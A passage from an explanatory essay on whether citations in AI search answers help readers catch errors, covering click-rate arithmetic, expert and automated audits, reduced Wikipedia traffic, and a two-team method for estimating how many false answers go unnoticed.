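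People can overcome a false source when they set out to research a question, as participants usually did in Shah and Ozgur's imaginary internet. This may not hold for someone who reads a summary and sees no reason to doubt it. People may check more when the answer affects them personally, but *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that much of the research uses general-knowledge or fact-checking questions instead.

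A better experiment would use all four combinations from the museum example, pairing true and false answers with pages that do or don't support them. Researchers would record whether people opened the page, whether they looked elsewhere, and what they believed afterwards. Opening the page should help people reject a false answer that the page doesn't support, but it might make a false answer more convincing when the page does support it. In that case, a higher click rate would not be an improvement. None of the experiments above separates these two effects.

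### Whether a few careful checkers are enough

Defenders of public citations can reply that most readers don't need to check. Few readers of an encyclopedia article look up its references, but one who does can correct the article for everyone. By the same reasoning, a few careful readers, journalists or automated checkers could find an AI system's errors and get them fixed.

If each reader has a 1 percent chance of clicking on a citation, about 300 readers are enough for a 95 percent chance that at least one clicks. But a click alone doesn't correct an error. If one in ten of those who click notices the error, and one in ten of those who notice reports it, a 95 percent chance of at least one report requires about 30,000 readers.

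Those readers must also see the same error. An encyclopedia article stays the same for everyone until somebody edits it, but a chat assistant writes a new answer for each user. The same Google search can also produce an overview with different sources on a later date. Public citations therefore help more with errors repeated across many answers than with an error in an answer only one person sees.

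Careful readers notice some problems with sources. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) describes a study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues in which 21 expert users compared AI search with ordinary search engines. The experts commonly found misrepresented sources and claims without citations, and they distrusted some of the forums, blogs and opinion pieces that the systems cited. But the researchers had asked them to evaluate the systems, so the study doesn't show how often experts notice such problems unprompted or whether anyone corrects them.

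Automated checkers can cover far more answers. The audit by Xu and colleagues shows that a team of three can find unsupported claims at scale, and others can reuse their published code and data. Claims that are supported but false would still pass these checks. Finding them requires a separate standard of accuracy, such as the physicians' criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used.

Errors in the sources may also be harder to correct when fewer people visit them. Wikipedia relies on its visitors to notice and fix mistakes, and it is one of the three sites that AI summaries cite most, according to Pew Research Center. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan that AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent. It is unknown whether errors there now last longer, since people who read only the summaries may not be the ones who would have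 edited the articles.

The reply could still be right, because even occasional checks might make companies and publishers more careful. To test it, researchers could start with answers they know to be false and track how many people saw each one before anyone reported it, how long the correction took, and whether the correction reached people who had already read the answer. They would need to count errors that the cited page supports separately from errors that it doesn't, because public citations may work well for unsupported errors and badly for supported ones. Companies have the usage records that such a study would need.

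Outsiders could estimate how many false answers go unnoticed by having two teams check the same answers. Suppose one team finds 40 false answers, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40 percent. If the teams worked independently and all false answers were equally easy to find, this suggests that the first team's 40 are about 40 percent of the total. There would then be about 100 false answers, of which both teams missed 42. The true number would be higher if some were hard for everyone to spot, such as those repeating a mistake found in many reputable sources.
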